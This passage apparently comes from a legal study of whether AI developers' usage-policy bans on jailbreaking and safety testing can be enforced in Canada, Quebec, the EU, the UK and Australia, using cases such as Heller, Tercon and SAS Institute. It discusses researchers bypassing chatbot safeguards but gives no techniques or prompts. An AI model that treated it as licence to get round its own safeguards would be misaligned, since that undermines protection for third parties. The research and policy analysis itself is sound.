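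This ranking is more reliable than a prediction about any one clause. No Canadian court appears to have decided whether a ban on AI safety testing is improvident, and the closest cases mostly concern arbitration. British Columbia's Court of Appeal held in *Petty* and *Williams* that it should defer to the first judge's assessment unless there was a clear and important error. Two judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar terms, and an appeal court might leave both decisions in place. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear the players' appeal in May 2024 (*Sharise Petty, et al. v. Niantic Inc., et al* docket), so *Heller* remains its main guidance on what makes a standard term improvident.

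## Can harm to the public void the term?

The people most at risk from a ban on safety testing may never have accepted the developer's terms, and *Heller* largely does not protect them. The Supreme Court of Canada majority wrote that unconscionability protects vulnerable people from loss or improvidence "to that party" in the bargain. An injury to a stranger from a hidden flaw is not obviously a loss to a party.

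Suppose the developer closes the Toronto student's account before the student can check whether the chatbot still gives the dangerous advice. It does, and a fifteen-year-old in Halifax later follows that advice and is hurt. This injury is the most serious consequence of the ban, but it adds almost nothing to the student's claim, because the teenager was not a party to the contract and the student's own losses would have been the same without the injury.

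### Does the context of the bargain include outsiders?

The student could point out that the *Heller* majority told judges to assess improvidence in context. But the circumstances it listed, such as the market price, help a judge decide whether a deal was unfair to the person who made it, not whether it harmed anyone else. For instance, a high price for a rescue at sea looks worse if other ships would have charged far less.

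A bargain can also be improvident if it unduly advantages the stronger party, which offers a more promising argument. A developer that decides who may test its safeguards gains some control over the evidence of its product's dangers. That control is worth more if the product is more dangerous, so the risk to people outside the contract helps show how large the advantage is.

This argument does not fit the student's situation well. The majority emphasised the stronger party's gain in cases of desperation, and the student was not desperate. The developer would also say it wants protection from criminals and that any control over bad news is a side effect.

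The student might also argue on behalf of other subscribers, who are all exposed to the chatbot's hidden flaws. The majority noted that arbitration was out of reach for Heller "and other drivers in his position". Those drivers had accepted Uber's terms and faced the same fee as Heller, so the reasoning could extend to other subscribers, and perhaps to children who use a parent's account. It would not extend to someone whom a stranger injures with a chatbot's help.

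### Theories about contracts that affect outsiders

Economists call harm that a transaction causes to outsiders an externality. Contract law mostly leaves externalities to regulators and to tort law, which lets injured people sue even if they have no contract with the person who harmed them.

Aditi Bagchi, an American contract scholar, challenged this division of labour in *Other People's Contracts* (2015), arguing that courts should consider outsiders' interests, particularly when interpreting unclear or incomplete terms. A judge unsure whether Mistral's ban on "similar testing" covered ordinary questions to a chatbot could then choose the reading that left more people safe. This approach would help much less against Anthropic's ban on unauthorized jailbreaking, which is fairly clear.

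A court hears from only two parties, though, and outsiders may disagree about what they want. The teenager in Halifax benefits if researchers find flaws, but also if fewer people try to defeat the safeguards. A regulator could consult parents, doctors and security experts before deciding which matters more, while a judge would have to rely mainly on the evidence the student and the developer could afford to present.

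Margaret Jane Radin makes a broader criticism in *Boilerplate* (2013). She argues that mass-market forms bind individuals who haven't really consented, and also that when a company uses the same form to remove the legal rights of millions of people, it replaces a legislature's rules with its own. The *Heller* majority didn't adopt this argument about democracy, but it quoted a later article by Radin to explain why the usual reasons for enforcing contracts may not apply to standard forms.

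Radin's argument fits AI developers' terms in one respect. A single user's promise not to test a chatbot has little effect on anyone else, but if every user makes the same promise, nobody outside the company can lawfully test it without the company's permission. The result resembles a regulation that no legislature passed. The argument fits poorly in another respect. Canadian legislation gives the public no general right to test a chatbot, so the developer has not taken away a right that people had before.

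Omri Ben-Shahar, who defended standard forms in a 2014 review of Radin's book, replied that legislatures often intend their rules as defaults that parties may change, and that consumers may get lower prices in exchange for giving up rights. Others rely on competition. The *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Heller* cites Russell Korobkin's view that courts misunderstand how the market disciplines sellers. These replies have some force when a harsh term harms the customer, who can at least be compensated with a lower price, but much less when it harms a stranger. A lower subscription price for the student does not compensate the teenager in Halifax, and few people choose a chatbot by comparing its rules for researchers.

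### Public policy does not require a weaker party

Under the doctrine of public policy, courts refuse to enforce terms that harm certain recognised public interests, even if the parties agreed to them freely. The claimant does not have to prove unequal bargaining power, so the university laboratory, which would probably fail the first part of the *Heller* test, could rely on public policy as easily as the student.

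It is hard to find a public interest that the courts recognise, because the traditional categories, or "heads", do not include safety research. They cover contracts to commit a crime or a civil wrong, contracts that harm the state (such as trading with an enemy in wartime), contracts that interfere with the justice system, contracts that undermine marriage or promote sexual immorality, and unreasonable restraints of trade.

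Courts rarely recognize new public policy grounds for voiding a term. The leading Canadian case concerned Charles Millar, a Toronto lawyer who left much of his estate to whichever woman in the city had the most children in the ten years after his death. Relatives argued that the prize was contrary to public policy. In 1938 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it and warned against inventing new grounds. The court said a judge should intervene only if the harm to the public is "substantially incontestable", a phrase it took from an English decision.

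There are good reasons for this caution. People need to know when they sign a contract whether a court will enforce it, and judges have no special authority to decide which social goals matter most. Justice Brown, who decided *Heller* on public policy grounds, agreed that judges must not use the doctrine to impose their personal views.

A ban on safety testing would be hard to void under the Millar standard. Reasonable people disagree about whether unrestricted testing makes chatbots safer or more dangerous, so the harm from a ban is contestable. A researcher would have a better chance arguing that a particular use of the ban falls within an existing category.

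Restraint of trade is one possible ground for voiding the term. Courts ask whether a restraint is reasonable between the parties and in the public interest, and they most often apply this test to promises not to compete with a former employer or with the buyer of a business. A small firm that audits chatbots for schools could argue that the ban stops it from practising its trade. The developer would reply that it has only set conditions on the use of its own service, and that the firm remains free to audit any developer that agrees. The developer would probably win, although the firm's argument would be stronger if all the leading companies refused permission.

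The category on the justice system also covers agreements to conceal crimes or stifle prosecutions, so it could void a promise to hide evidence that a developer had committed fraud. But most safety flaws are not evidence of a crime, and Justice Brown's opinion concerned a different part of the category.

### Justice Brown's argument in Heller

Justice Brown held that courts will not enforce a term that denies people access to independent dispute resolution according to law. Neither side had argued public policy, but he noted that a court may raise it on its own. He called Uber's clause an agreement "not to arbitrate", because the fee barred Heller from bringing any claim, however strong.

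He noted that judges once refused to enforce any arbitration agreement that took disputes away from the courts, because they thought only a court could provide justice. Legislatures then passed statutes encouraging arbitration, and judges came to accept it as a comparable alternative. Those statutes changed public policy on arbitration, but they didn't change the underlying rule that people must have some way to enforce their rights. He reasoned that if an arbitration clause makes arbitration impossible, courts no longer have a reason to respect it.

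Justice Brown also refused to distinguish between a clause that forbids legal action and one that makes it too costly. He relied on *Novamaze* (1995), an Australian case about a franchise agreement that let the franchisor take control of the franchisee's business if either side even threatened to sue. Few owners would risk their livelihood to bring a lawsuit, even though the agreement did not forbid one. During the *Heller* hearing, Uber's lawyer would not concede that even a $10 billion fee would necessarily block access to justice, though Justice Brown thought it obvious that it would.

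To decide whether a restriction causes undue hardship, Justice Brown considered the size of the disputes likely to arise, the parties' bargaining positions, and any attempt to tailor the restriction to their circumstances. Uber had made no such attempt. The arbitration rules it chose offered a faster procedure for smaller claims, which included any claim under US$2 million. Unequal bargaining power made hardship more likely to be undue, but he said a complete ban on dispute resolution would be invalid even between sophisticated parties.

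No other judge joined his opinion. It still carries some weight because it relies on much older authority and because the majority approvingly quoted his finding that only Heller would suffer undue hardship.

Justice Brown's approach could be used against some of the clauses that accompany a ban on testing. Anthropic's users waive claims under the laws of other jurisdictions and agree not to oppose an injunction. Both promises directly restrict access to justice, so a judge who disliked the majority's version of unconscionability could refuse to enforce them on his narrower ground.

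The ban itself is different, because a user who is forbidden to jailbreak a chatbot can still sue its developer. A researcher would have to argue that the ban keeps other people from proving their claims. Suppose the Halifax teenager's parents want to sue. Their expert may need to reproduce the conversation, and if the developer closes the expert's account for bypassing a safeguard, the parents may never learn whether they have a case. The ban is seldom a complete barrier once a lawsuit is under way, because a court can order the developer to produce records or allow an inspection, but it could be a serious barrier before then. This argument might protect an expert preparing for litigation, but a court would have to extend Justice Brown's reasoning much further to protect the student, who was not investigating a legal claim.

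### The three questions in Tercon

Public policy can also defeat an otherwise valid clause because of how a party has behaved. The main authority is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Tercon Contractors Ltd. v. British Columbia (Minister of Transportation and Highways)* (2010). British Columbia invited six companies to bid to build a highway and gave the job to one of them, Brentwood. The province knew that Brentwood was really bidding with a company outside the six, which was against the rules, and it took steps to hide the joint bid. Tercon, the other finalist, sued for its lost profit. The province relied on a clause that denied bidders any compensation "as a result of participating" in the process.

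All nine judges agreed that a court should ask up to three questions about such a clause:

- Does the clause, properly interpreted, apply to what happened?
- If so, was it unconscionable when the parties made the contract?
- If not, does an overriding public policy outweigh the "very strong" public interest in enforcing contracts?

The person trying to escape the clause must prove the overriding public policy. The framework mostly concerns exclusion clauses, which limit or remove one party's liability, but the court said it applies to an exclusion clause "or other contractual term". A researcher could therefore ask a court to apply it to a usage policy.

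The framework would help the student on timing. Ogilvie explains in *Exemption Clauses and Fundamental Breach in Contract* that the court assesses unconscionability at the time of the contract, but public policy when a party seeks to enforce it. In assessing public policy, the court would therefore consider a dangerous answer that the student discovered months after signing up, and everything the developer did after learning of it.

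It is much less clear what a court would accept as an overriding public policy. Five judges ruled for Tercon on the first question and did not consider the third. Only Justice Binnie, writing for the four dissenters, discussed public policy in any detail. O'Byrne stressed in *Assessing Exclusion Clauses* that the court was unanimous only about the bare framework, so Binnie's remarks on public policy remain part of a dissent.

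Justice Binnie gave fraud and crime as examples of conduct that would override a clause. Ogilvie could not tell whether the doctrine extended much beyond them. An earlier judge had spoken more broadly of refusing to enforce clauses on "policy" grounds. Justice Binnie wrote "public policy" instead, and if that meant only illegality, courts had lost some freedom to reject unfair terms. On that reading, the doctrine would probably not stop a developer from enforcing a ban on jailbreaking, since enforcing the ban is neither fraudulent nor criminal.

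The dissenters would have enforced the clause against Tercon despite the province's conduct. They considered disputes about ineligible bidders the "bread and butter" of construction litigation. They also thought that contractors who disliked the province's terms could refuse to bid, and that the province would have to change its approach if enough of them did. That reasoning does not apply well to safety research, because the province needed bidders to build its highway, while an AI developer may not mind losing its critics. The people at risk from a hidden flaw also have no say in whether researchers accept the terms.

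The majority's approach is more helpful to researchers, even though it did not mention public policy as a separate ground. Justice Cromwell considered the need for transparency "for the public at large" in public procurement when he interpreted the clause, and concluded that the parties had not meant to excuse a process open to an ineligible bidder. Bagchi later recommended a similar approach. O'Byrne's explanation is that bidders accepted the risk of an honest mistake, but not the risk that a government would deliberately break its own rules and conceal the breach.

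A researcher could make a similar argument about account closure. A user might accept that a developer will sometimes close the wrong account, but not that it will use this power to suppress a report of a dangerous flaw. The researcher's argument would be weaker, though, because Justice Cromwell relied on a British Columbia statute that required fairness and openness in public tenders, and no comparable statute applies to a private contract for a chatbot.

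### A supplier that hid a dangerous defect

Justice Binnie's main example of a commercial clause that a court should refuse to enforce came from *Plas-Tex Canada Ltd. et al. v. Dow Chemical of Canada Ltd*, a 2004 decision of the Alberta Court of Appeal. Dow sold plastic resin to a group of companies that made and installed pipes to carry natural gas to rural co-operatives. Dow knew the resin was defective. Instead of warning the buyers, it added clauses to one of the contracts to make the buyer responsible for any loss. The pipes cracked and leaked gas. The companies paid for extensive repairs, lost customers and went bankrupt, and the provincial government eventually banned the pipe.

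The court described Dow's conduct as unconscionable and refused to let it rely on the clauses, although Justice Binnie later used the case to illustrate public policy. The buyers were businesses, and according to the summary of the ruling, Dow lost the protection of the clauses because it had kept silent about a danger. The summary does not mention a buyer unable to protect itself. The unconscionability label matters for researchers because a university laboratory could use this reasoning more easily than the *Heller* test.

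Dow also owed a duty to warn group companies with which it had no contract. The Canadian Standards Association had certified the resin, but the court agreed with the trial judge that this did not help Dow. By the same logic, neither internal red teaming nor an outside certificate would excuse a developer's silence about a flaw it knew was dangerous.

A clause that stops people from finding a defect is in one way worse than one that limits liability for a known defect. Dow's clause affected who would pay for the damage, but it did not prevent anyone from examining the resin. A ban on testing can keep a danger hidden, so that injured people never learn whom to sue.

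In other ways Dow's conduct was worse than a developer's. Dow knew about a specific defect before it made the contract. A developer knows in general that people can jailbreak its models, and usually says so, but it may not know about the flaw a particular researcher would find. It may also be looking for such flaws itself. And even if a developer bans testing, an injured person who never accepted the contract can still sue for negligence.

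The comparison therefore depends mainly on what the developer knows and what it does with the ban.

| | Dow | Developer unaware of the flaw | Developer hiding a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knew of the defect before the sale | Knows only that its models sometimes fail | Knows from its own tests or an outsider's report |
| Effect of the clause | Shifts the cost of the damage to the buyer | Restricts who may look for flaws | Helps to keep the flaw secret |
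| Claim that public policy overrides the clause | Strong | Weak | Fairly strong |

A developer could move from the middle column to the last one just by reading a researcher's report. If it then left the flaw in place and used the ban to threaten the researcher into silence, its position would look much like Dow's, and a court might well refuse to enforce the ban.

The developer had the student's report for a month and did not reply, which looks bad. However, it closed the account only after the student had published, so the closure prevented a retest but did not keep the flaw secret. A judge could suspect retaliation and still find the developer's conduct much less serious than selling defective gas pipe and saying nothing.

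### When confidentiality gives way

Some researchers have promised to keep their findings secret, for example so that they could join a bug bounty programme or get early access to a model. English courts developed an exception to such duties of secrecy over more than a century.

In *Gartside v Outram* (1856), a firm of wool brokers tried to stop a former clerk from revealing information about its business. The clerk alleged that the firm had defrauded its customers. The judge held that nobody can be bound to keep a fraud secret, a principle that became known as the iniquity rule. The Court of Appeal extended it in *Initial Services v Putterill* (1967). A laundry company's former sales manager had given a newspaper documents that allegedly revealed a price-fixing arrangement and a misleading explanation for higher prices. The court allowed his defence to go to trial. Lord Denning said that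 the exception to confidentiality covered any misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest, but that disclosure had to be to someone with a proper interest in receiving it. That would often be the police or a regulator, and only sometimes the press.

*Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans*, decided by the same court in 1984, is the closest of the three to AI safety research. Lion made the Intoximeter 3000, which police used to measure alcohol on drivers' breath. Two former employees gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on its accuracy. Lion had not necessarily done anything wrong, but the court held that the exception did not require misconduct. Inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions, and the court found that the public interest in knowing about that risk outweighed Lion's right to keep the documents secret.

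A confidential report on a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice could qualify for similar reasons. The researcher would need evidence of a serious danger, but not proof that the developer had broken the law or meant harm. The researcher would also have to disclose only what people needed to know. Publishing the failure rate and the type of harm would be much easier to defend than publishing a prompt that anyone could copy.

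The exception is less certain in Canada. Judges in the common-law provinces have drawn on the English cases, but the Supreme Court of Canada does not appear to have settled how far the exception extends when a commercial contract expressly requires secrecy. A developer could argue that a researcher who accepted money or privileged access in return for silence should have to keep the bargain. Quebec's Civil Code has a clearer rule, which protects a person who reveals a trade secret if the general interest outweighed keeping it secret, and specifically mentions public health and safety.

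The Supreme Court has allowed danger to the public to override duties of secrecy stronger than those in a commercial contract. In *Smith v Jones* (1999), a psychiatrist hired by a defence lawyer learned that the accused planned to kidnap and kill women in Vancouver. The court held that a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group could override solicitor-client privilege. Few chatbot flaws would meet that test, but privilege is among the most protected forms of confidentiality in Canadian law, so a court should require less to override an ordinary commercial agreement.

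### Why disclosure is easier to defend than probing

The confidentiality exception releases people from a duty to stay silent about what they already know, but it does not give them a right to investigate. The former employees in *Lion Laboratories* had come across the documents through their work, and the court did not suggest that a member of the public could have entered Lion's premises to look for them.

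The case does help researchers who break a rule to get their evidence. One judge acknowledged that the information was "unlawfully taken in breach of confidence", but the court still allowed publication. A developer might not be able to suppress a report merely because the tests behind it breached the usage policy. But allowing publication does not mean approving the method, so the developer could still close the account and claim any losses that the testing itself caused.

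Canada's Copyright Act makes a similar distinction. It lets people copy software to look for security flaws, but only with the consent of whoever owns or runs the computer system. Anyone who then wants to publish a flaw in a program must give the copyright owner adequate notice, unless the public interest in immediate publication outweighs the owner's interest in being told first. Parliament was evidently willing to let the public interest override a company's wishes about disclosure, but not about access to its systems. A judge looking for guidance on public policy could reasonably do the same, which would weaken the public policy argument of anyone who jailbreaks a chatbot on the developer's servers.

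The confidentiality exception does little for the student, who never promised to keep the results secret. It matters more to paid testers and to a laboratory whose paper quotes confidential correspondence about an unfixed flaw.

### The public interest in keeping safeguards intact

A developer defending its ban would also appeal to the public interest. Safeguards exist partly to protect third parties, including the targets of people who ask chatbots for help with violence or fraud. A method for bypassing safeguards can spread quickly once published, and it may give access to several kinds of dangerous material. Large numbers of test messages can also make real attackers harder to spot.

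The researcher would reply that criminals do not obey usage policies. A contractual ban mostly restrains people who care about keeping their promises, who are also the most likely to report what they find. The flaw exists whether or not a researcher looks for it. This reply is persuasive but incomplete, because the ban also gives the developer a simple legal basis for closing a criminal's account, which the developer would lose if a court declared the ban void for everyone.

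The third *Tercon* question concerns enforcement in particular circumstances, so a judge could refuse to enforce the ban against one careful study and leave it in place for other users. That would reduce the danger to the public, but the next researcher would not know whether a judge would consider their study careful enough.

To weigh the two interests, a judge would need to know how often the flaw appears in ordinary use and how badly it could hurt someone. The judge would also want to know whether the researcher could have found it without bypassing a safeguard, whether the developer would have given permission, and how quickly the developer repairs flaws that outsiders report. The developer should be able to show that published jailbreaks have helped people cause harm, and that its ban prevents some of that harm.

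The developer holds much of that evidence, including the conversation logs, its own test results and the record of how it handled earlier requests for permission. The researcher has to prove the overriding public policy but may see these records only after a long and expensive legal dispute over access. Published research is no substitute, because nobody has measured how much testing the terms prevent.

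The university laboratory would be better placed than the student to meet this burden. It could use its 20,000 messages to show how often the chatbot fails, its ethics approval would help show that it planned the study responsibly, and the university could pay for expert witnesses. The legal advice and resources that weaken its claim of unequal bargaining power would not count against it here. It would still have to explain why it never asked the developer for permission.

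## Do consumer protection and unfair terms statutes reach further?

If a consumer in British Columbia accuses a company of an unconscionable practice, the company has to prove that it did not engage in one. Under *Heller* or *Tercon*, the student in Toronto bears the burden of proof, as the person challenging the term.

Some consumer statutes let a judge rule against a company because its terms are harsh, even if the consumer was not especially vulnerable. Others ban particular terms outright, so the judge only has to decide whether a clause falls under the ban. Most of these laws protect only consumers, which excludes much organised research.

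### Ontario's rules on unfair practices

Under Ontario's *Consumer Protection Act, 2002*, a company commits an unfair practice if it makes an unconscionable representation. An offer can be a representation, so the rule can apply to the terms on which a company offers its service. A court may consider whether the company knew or should have known that the deal was "excessively one-sided", or that its terms were so adverse to the consumer as to be inequitable. A company that wrote the terms would find it hard to deny knowing what they said. The consumer's inability to protect their own interests is another factor but not a requirement, so a judge could rule for the student on the terms alone.

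A consumer can rescind the contract, which cancels it as if it had never existed. Rescission would be a strong defence for a researcher if the developer demanded money under an indemnity like Anthropic's, because the indemnity would be cancelled too. But it does little for a student who wants their account back, because it cancels the contract that provided the account. The student could also claim damages, including punitive damages, although the actual loss is small.

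The consumer must also give notice within a year of making the contract, unless a judge excuses the delay in the interest of justice. Someone who signed up for homework help two years before testing the chatbot would need that exception, or would have to argue that each renewal created a new contract.

In December 2023, Ontario passed a replacement statute, the *Consumer Protection Act, 2023*. Under the new Act, it is in itself an unconscionable act to include terms that make a contract excessively one-sided or that are so "harsh, oppressive or adverse" as to make it inequitable. Under the old Act, these are only factors that a judge may weigh. The change would help most with Anthropic's indemnity, which the student could attack without addressing bargaining power.

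The new Act still had no start date in spring 2026. In June the province made *O. Reg. 173/26* (2026), a regulation under the old Act, so the student should assume the 2002 rules still apply.

### British Columbia's reversed burden of proof

Under British Columbia's *Business Practices and Consumer Protection Act* (2004), a judge must consider all the circumstances that the company knew or ought to have known. These include whether it took advantage of the consumer's inability to protect their own interests, and whether the terms were so harsh or adverse as to be inequitable. The transaction does not bind the consumer unless the company shows that it did nothing unconscionable.

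The Act also covers unconscionable conduct after the contract is made. Under *Heller*, a court looks only at the bargain as it stood at the start, which is a poor fit for a researcher whose main complaint is that the developer closed an account in response to a critical report. If the student lived in Vancouver, they could argue that the closure itself was unconscionable, and the developer would have to explain why it ignored the report for a month and then acted within a week of publication. The developer might have a good explanation, such as a routine review that happened to find the jailbreaks, but it would have to produce evidence.

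The amendments that the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia (2025) passed also help the developer, because a court may now hold a consumer to all or part of a contract if releasing them would be unjust. A judge who found the indemnity unconscionable could free the student from it and still enforce the ban on bypassing safeguards, which is probably the result most judges would want.

The same amendments restrict changes to subscription contracts. A company may change a term on its own only if the original contract said that term could change, and it must send the consumer the new text and an explanation 30 to 60 days beforehand. Otherwise the change is void. If a chatbot plan counts as a subscription contract, a developer that adds a ban on testing to its usage policy without this notice may be unable to enforce the ban against existing subscribers in the province. The rule is due to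 take effect on August 1, 2026, according to British Columbia's government (2026).

### Laws that protect consumer reviews

In March 2025 British Columbia also banned any consumer contract term that "has the effect of prohibiting" a consumer from posting or otherwise communicating a review of the goods, the services or the transaction. Such a term is void, and a company that uses one commits an offence. *Bill 4* (2026), a guide to the amendments from the regulator, Consumer Protection BC, indicates that the ban took effect immediately. The United States has had a similar law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act, since 2016.

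Ontario's 2023 Act contains a slightly wider version, which also protects reviews of the company itself and voids any term that stops a consumer from complaining to the ministry. Gowling WLG's *Ontario's New Consumer Protection Act* notes that including a prohibited term will be an offence once the Act is in force, and that the consumer will be able to cancel the contract within a year. Fasken's *The New Ontario Consumer Protection Act* (2023) points out that Ontario borrowed the idea from Alberta but left out Alberta's express protection against claims for damages over a review. An Ontario company could not rely on a gag clause but might still try to sue on some other ground.

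Neither province's provision defines a review. A report on how a chatbot answered 200 messages is a customer's assessment of a service, so a judge could easily call it a review. The developer would argue that the legislatures meant comments about restaurants and furnace repairs, not instructions for defeating a safety system. But the student left out the dangerous methods and the wording that produced them, so the report looks much more like a review than a set of instructions.

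Free users may have more trouble relying on Ontario's 2023 Act, which defines a consumer contract as one to supply something "for payment". But payment means "consideration of any kind", and Pandit and colleagues found that five of the six chatbot providers they studied reserved the right to train their models on consumers' conversations unless the consumer opted out. A user could argue that those conversations count as payment.

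These laws would defeat Anthropic's clause on reputational harm if a court read it to cover criticism. They would do much less about the ban on jailbreaking. The student could argue that a ban on gathering evidence in effect prevents an honest review, but users can still review the answers they get in ordinary use, and the developer would say that it closed the account because of the tests, not the report. The laws also don't release a researcher from the secrecy rules of a bug bounty, since a bounty hunter supplies a service to the developer rather than buying one.

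### Quebec's rules on abusive clauses

Quebec controls standard form contracts more directly than the other provinces. Under article 1379 of its Civil Code, a contract is one of adhesion if one party imposed or drafted its essential terms and the other could not negotiate them. Article 1437 applies to these contracts and to all consumer contracts. It makes an abusive clause null or lets the judge reduce the obligation the clause creates. A clause is abusive if it harms the weaker party so excessively and unreasonably that it is contrary to good faith. The parties cannot contract out of these rules, as Mondaq's *Not all franchise agreements are contracts of adhesion* explains.

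In *Hydro-Québec c. Terrassement St-Louis inc* (2025), the Quebec Court of Appeal applied article 1437 to an arbitration clause that the province's electricity company had imposed on a small business. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the court considered the clause's requirement of three arbitrators a denial of justice because so little money was in dispute, and declared the clause null. The business had to show that the contract was one of adhesion and that the clause was abusive. Although the facts resemble *Heller*, it did not have to show that it had misunderstood the clause or depended on Hydro-Québec.

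Using the power to reduce an obligation, a Quebec judge could limit Anthropic's indemnity to losses that a user's own misconduct causes to third parties, which is more sensible than enforcing it in full or striking it out. The ban on jailbreaking would be harder to call abusive, for the same reasons that it would probably survive *Heller*.

A usage policy might fail for a different reason. Under article 1435, a clause in a separate document is null if nobody expressly brought it to the consumer's attention, unless the company proves that the consumer knew of it anyway. In *Dell Computer v Union des consommateurs* (2007), however, the Supreme Court of Canada held that terms behind a clear hyperlink were not a separate document, because customers could reach them easily. A policy one click away from the main terms would probably be treated the same way. Even if it weren't, the company could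 prove that a researcher knew of the policy if she had cited it in an ethics application.

Under section 8 of Quebec's Consumer Protection Act, a consumer can ask a court to annul a contract or reduce their obligations if the disproportion between the parties' obligations is so great that it amounts to exploitation, or if the consumer's obligation is "excessive, harsh or unconscionable". In *Gareau Auto v CIBC* (1989), the Quebec Court of Appeal treated these as separate grounds. A judge assesses disproportion objectively, by comparing what each side gives, but considers the consumer's own situation when deciding whether an obligation is excessive. An unlimited indemnity would burden a student far more than a salaried engineer, so the student would do better to rely on the second ground.

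Section 11, which applies whether or not a term is harsh, may matter even more. It prohibits any term that lets a merchant decide unilaterally that a consumer has failed to meet an obligation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's account-closure clauses look vulnerable in Quebec because both depend on the company's own view of whether a breach occurred. Striking them out would not make jailbreaking lawful, but the developer would have to be able to prove a breach rather than assert one.

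Quebec's definition of a consumer also favours researchers. It covers any natural person except "a merchant who obtains goods or services for the purposes of ...", according to *Consumer Protection Laws*, a guide by ELFA, an American trade association for equipment lenders. The student would not have to show a personal purpose, as they would in Ontario, and a research grant does not make a student a merchant.

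A university is not a natural person, so the laboratory could not use the Consumer Protection Act. It could try article 1437, since Mondaq's *Abusive arbitration clauses* shows that the protection of adhering parties extends to businesses. But it would have to prove that the terms were non-negotiable, and its lawyers never asked to negotiate them. Its contract also names California law, and Quebec generally holds organisations to the law they chose.

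### The "significant imbalance" test in Europe

In the European Union, consumers do not have to prove the first half of the *Heller* test. Under the 1993 directive on unfair terms, they only have to point to a term that the parties did not negotiate individually. The term is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally stands. The United Kingdom kept the same test in the Consumer Rights Act 2015.

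In *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage, the EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply the test. A judge compares the consumer's position under the term with what it would be under national law without the term. To assess good faith, the judge asks whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably have assumed that the consumer would accept the term in individual negotiations.

Most consumers would accept a ban on breaking a chatbot's safeguards, so the ban would probably survive. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in turning over the spaces, and a reasonable motorist would have agreed to the charge. The case would help a developer in Britain, which has at least as good a reason to protect its safeguards.

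The developer might also argue that judges cannot review the ban, because the test does not apply to clear terms that define the main subject of the contract, and it sells a safeguarded chatbot. That argument goes too far, because the ban regulates how customers behave, and by the same reasoning almost any restriction would define the product.

OpenAI gives European consumers fairer terms than Canadians get. Europeans can sue in their local courts under their own country's law, and OpenAI must act "reasonably and objectively" when it decides that someone has breached the terms. It generally has to warn them before terminating an account, so that they can export their data. But both sets of terms contain the same ban on bypassing safety mitigations. This suggests that OpenAI's lawyers expected European law to affect enforcement of the ban more than the ban itself.

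Restrictions on speaking are more open to challenge. The clearest example is the limit on reporting serious incidents that Pandit and colleagues found in Mistral's EU terms. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, so this limit would leave a consumer worse off than the law does. It is hard to imagine a consumer agreeing to it in a real negotiation, or a court finding that it met the good faith requirement.

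A European student would probably keep consumer status even after publishing. In *Schrems v Facebook* (2018), Facebook argued that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had become a professional by writing books, giving lectures and raising money for lawsuits. The Court of Justice held that neither his expertise nor his campaigning stopped him from being a consumer in relation to his private account. The case concerned where he could sue, but the directive defines a consumer similarly. An employee who tests chatbots for a living would be in a weaker position, and the directive does not cover the laboratory. OpenAI's European terms require anyone who uses the service for business to resolve disputes in San Francisco under California law.

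Like *Heller*, the European test does not count the danger that an undiscovered flaw poses to strangers.

### The right to study and test software

The EU's Software Directive (2009) also protects testing directly, whether or not the tester is a consumer. Article 5(3) allows a person with the right to use a copy of a computer program to "observe, study or test the functioning of the program" to work out the ideas and principles behind it, provided they do so while loading, running or otherwise using the program as they are entitled to. Article 8 makes any contract term to the contrary void.

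*SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012) shows how much this can achieve. SAS, an American company, made statistical software for which customers wrote scripts in the SAS language. World Programming, a small British competitor, bought copies of a learning edition, studied how they behaved and wrote a cheaper program that ran the same scripts. SAS objected that the learning edition's licence did not allow this use. The Court of Justice held that SAS could not use the licence to stop a lawful user from studying how the program worked, as long as the user did not copy the protected code. The English courts then ruled for World Programming.

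In the United States, SAS sued over much the same conduct and won US$79 million, partly because the American courts enforced the licence against World Programming. In 2018, the English High Court refused to enforce that judgment, among other reasons because of the public policy behind the directive. The refusal could show a Canadian judge what a clear statutory right adds to the vague public policy arguments available in Canada.

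But article 5(3) protects someone with the right to use "a copy" of a program, and a chatbot user does not get a copy of the model. The model runs on the developer's servers. The student does have a copy of the phone app, but the app only sends messages to the system that the student wants to test and displays the replies.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have decided whether the right covers online services. Until it does, it is safer to assume that the right does not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. A researcher could argue that it should, since otherwise companies could avoid it by never handing over their software. The argument makes sense as policy, and the student's tests would only involve running the service with unusual inputs. But the directive's wording counts against it, as does its purpose, which was to limit what copyright owners could do with copies they had sold or licensed.

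The directive is much more useful for downloadable models. A laboratory in Paris that runs one on its own computers has a copy and can probably test it whatever the licence says. Some doubt remains because the directive protects computer programs, and a model's weights are a very large set of numbers. The software that runs the weights is clearly a program, but a court might have to decide whether the weights are part of it.

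### Penalties in Australia

Australian law voids an unfair term in a standard form contract with a consumer or small business. A term is unfair if it causes a significant imbalance, is not reasonably necessary to protect the company's legitimate interests, and would cause detriment, "whether financial or otherwise", if applied. Non-financial losses therefore count, a point *Heller* left open and one that matters to researchers because their losses are rarely financial. The company must prove that the term is reasonably necessary.

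A ban on testing is probably hardest to defend in Australia, because the developer has to justify the breadth of the clause with evidence. To defend a ban on jailbreaking, the developer would have to show why it needs a rule with no exception for careful, harmless testing. A court might accept the difficulty of telling researchers from criminals as a reason for that ban, but not for a clause that forbids all testing or punishes embarrassing results.

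Until November 9, 2023, a company that used an unfair term risked only losing the term. Since then it can also face a penalty of up to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained or, if a court cannot work out that benefit, 30 per cent of its turnover for the period. Each unfair term counts separately. This gives companies more reason to remove doubtful clauses that they might otherwise keep in the hope that customers believe they are enforceable.

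Foreign companies cannot easily avoid Australia's unfair terms law. In *Karpik v Carnival* (2023), a Canadian passenger took a cruise from Sydney on which COVID-19 broke out. His ticket contract used American terms, which waived class actions and sent disputes to the United States. The High Court of Australia held that the waiver was unfair and void, and that he could join the class action in Australia. The ruling would not obviously help a student who used a chatbot in Toronto, because the passenger's case had a much closer connection with Australia.

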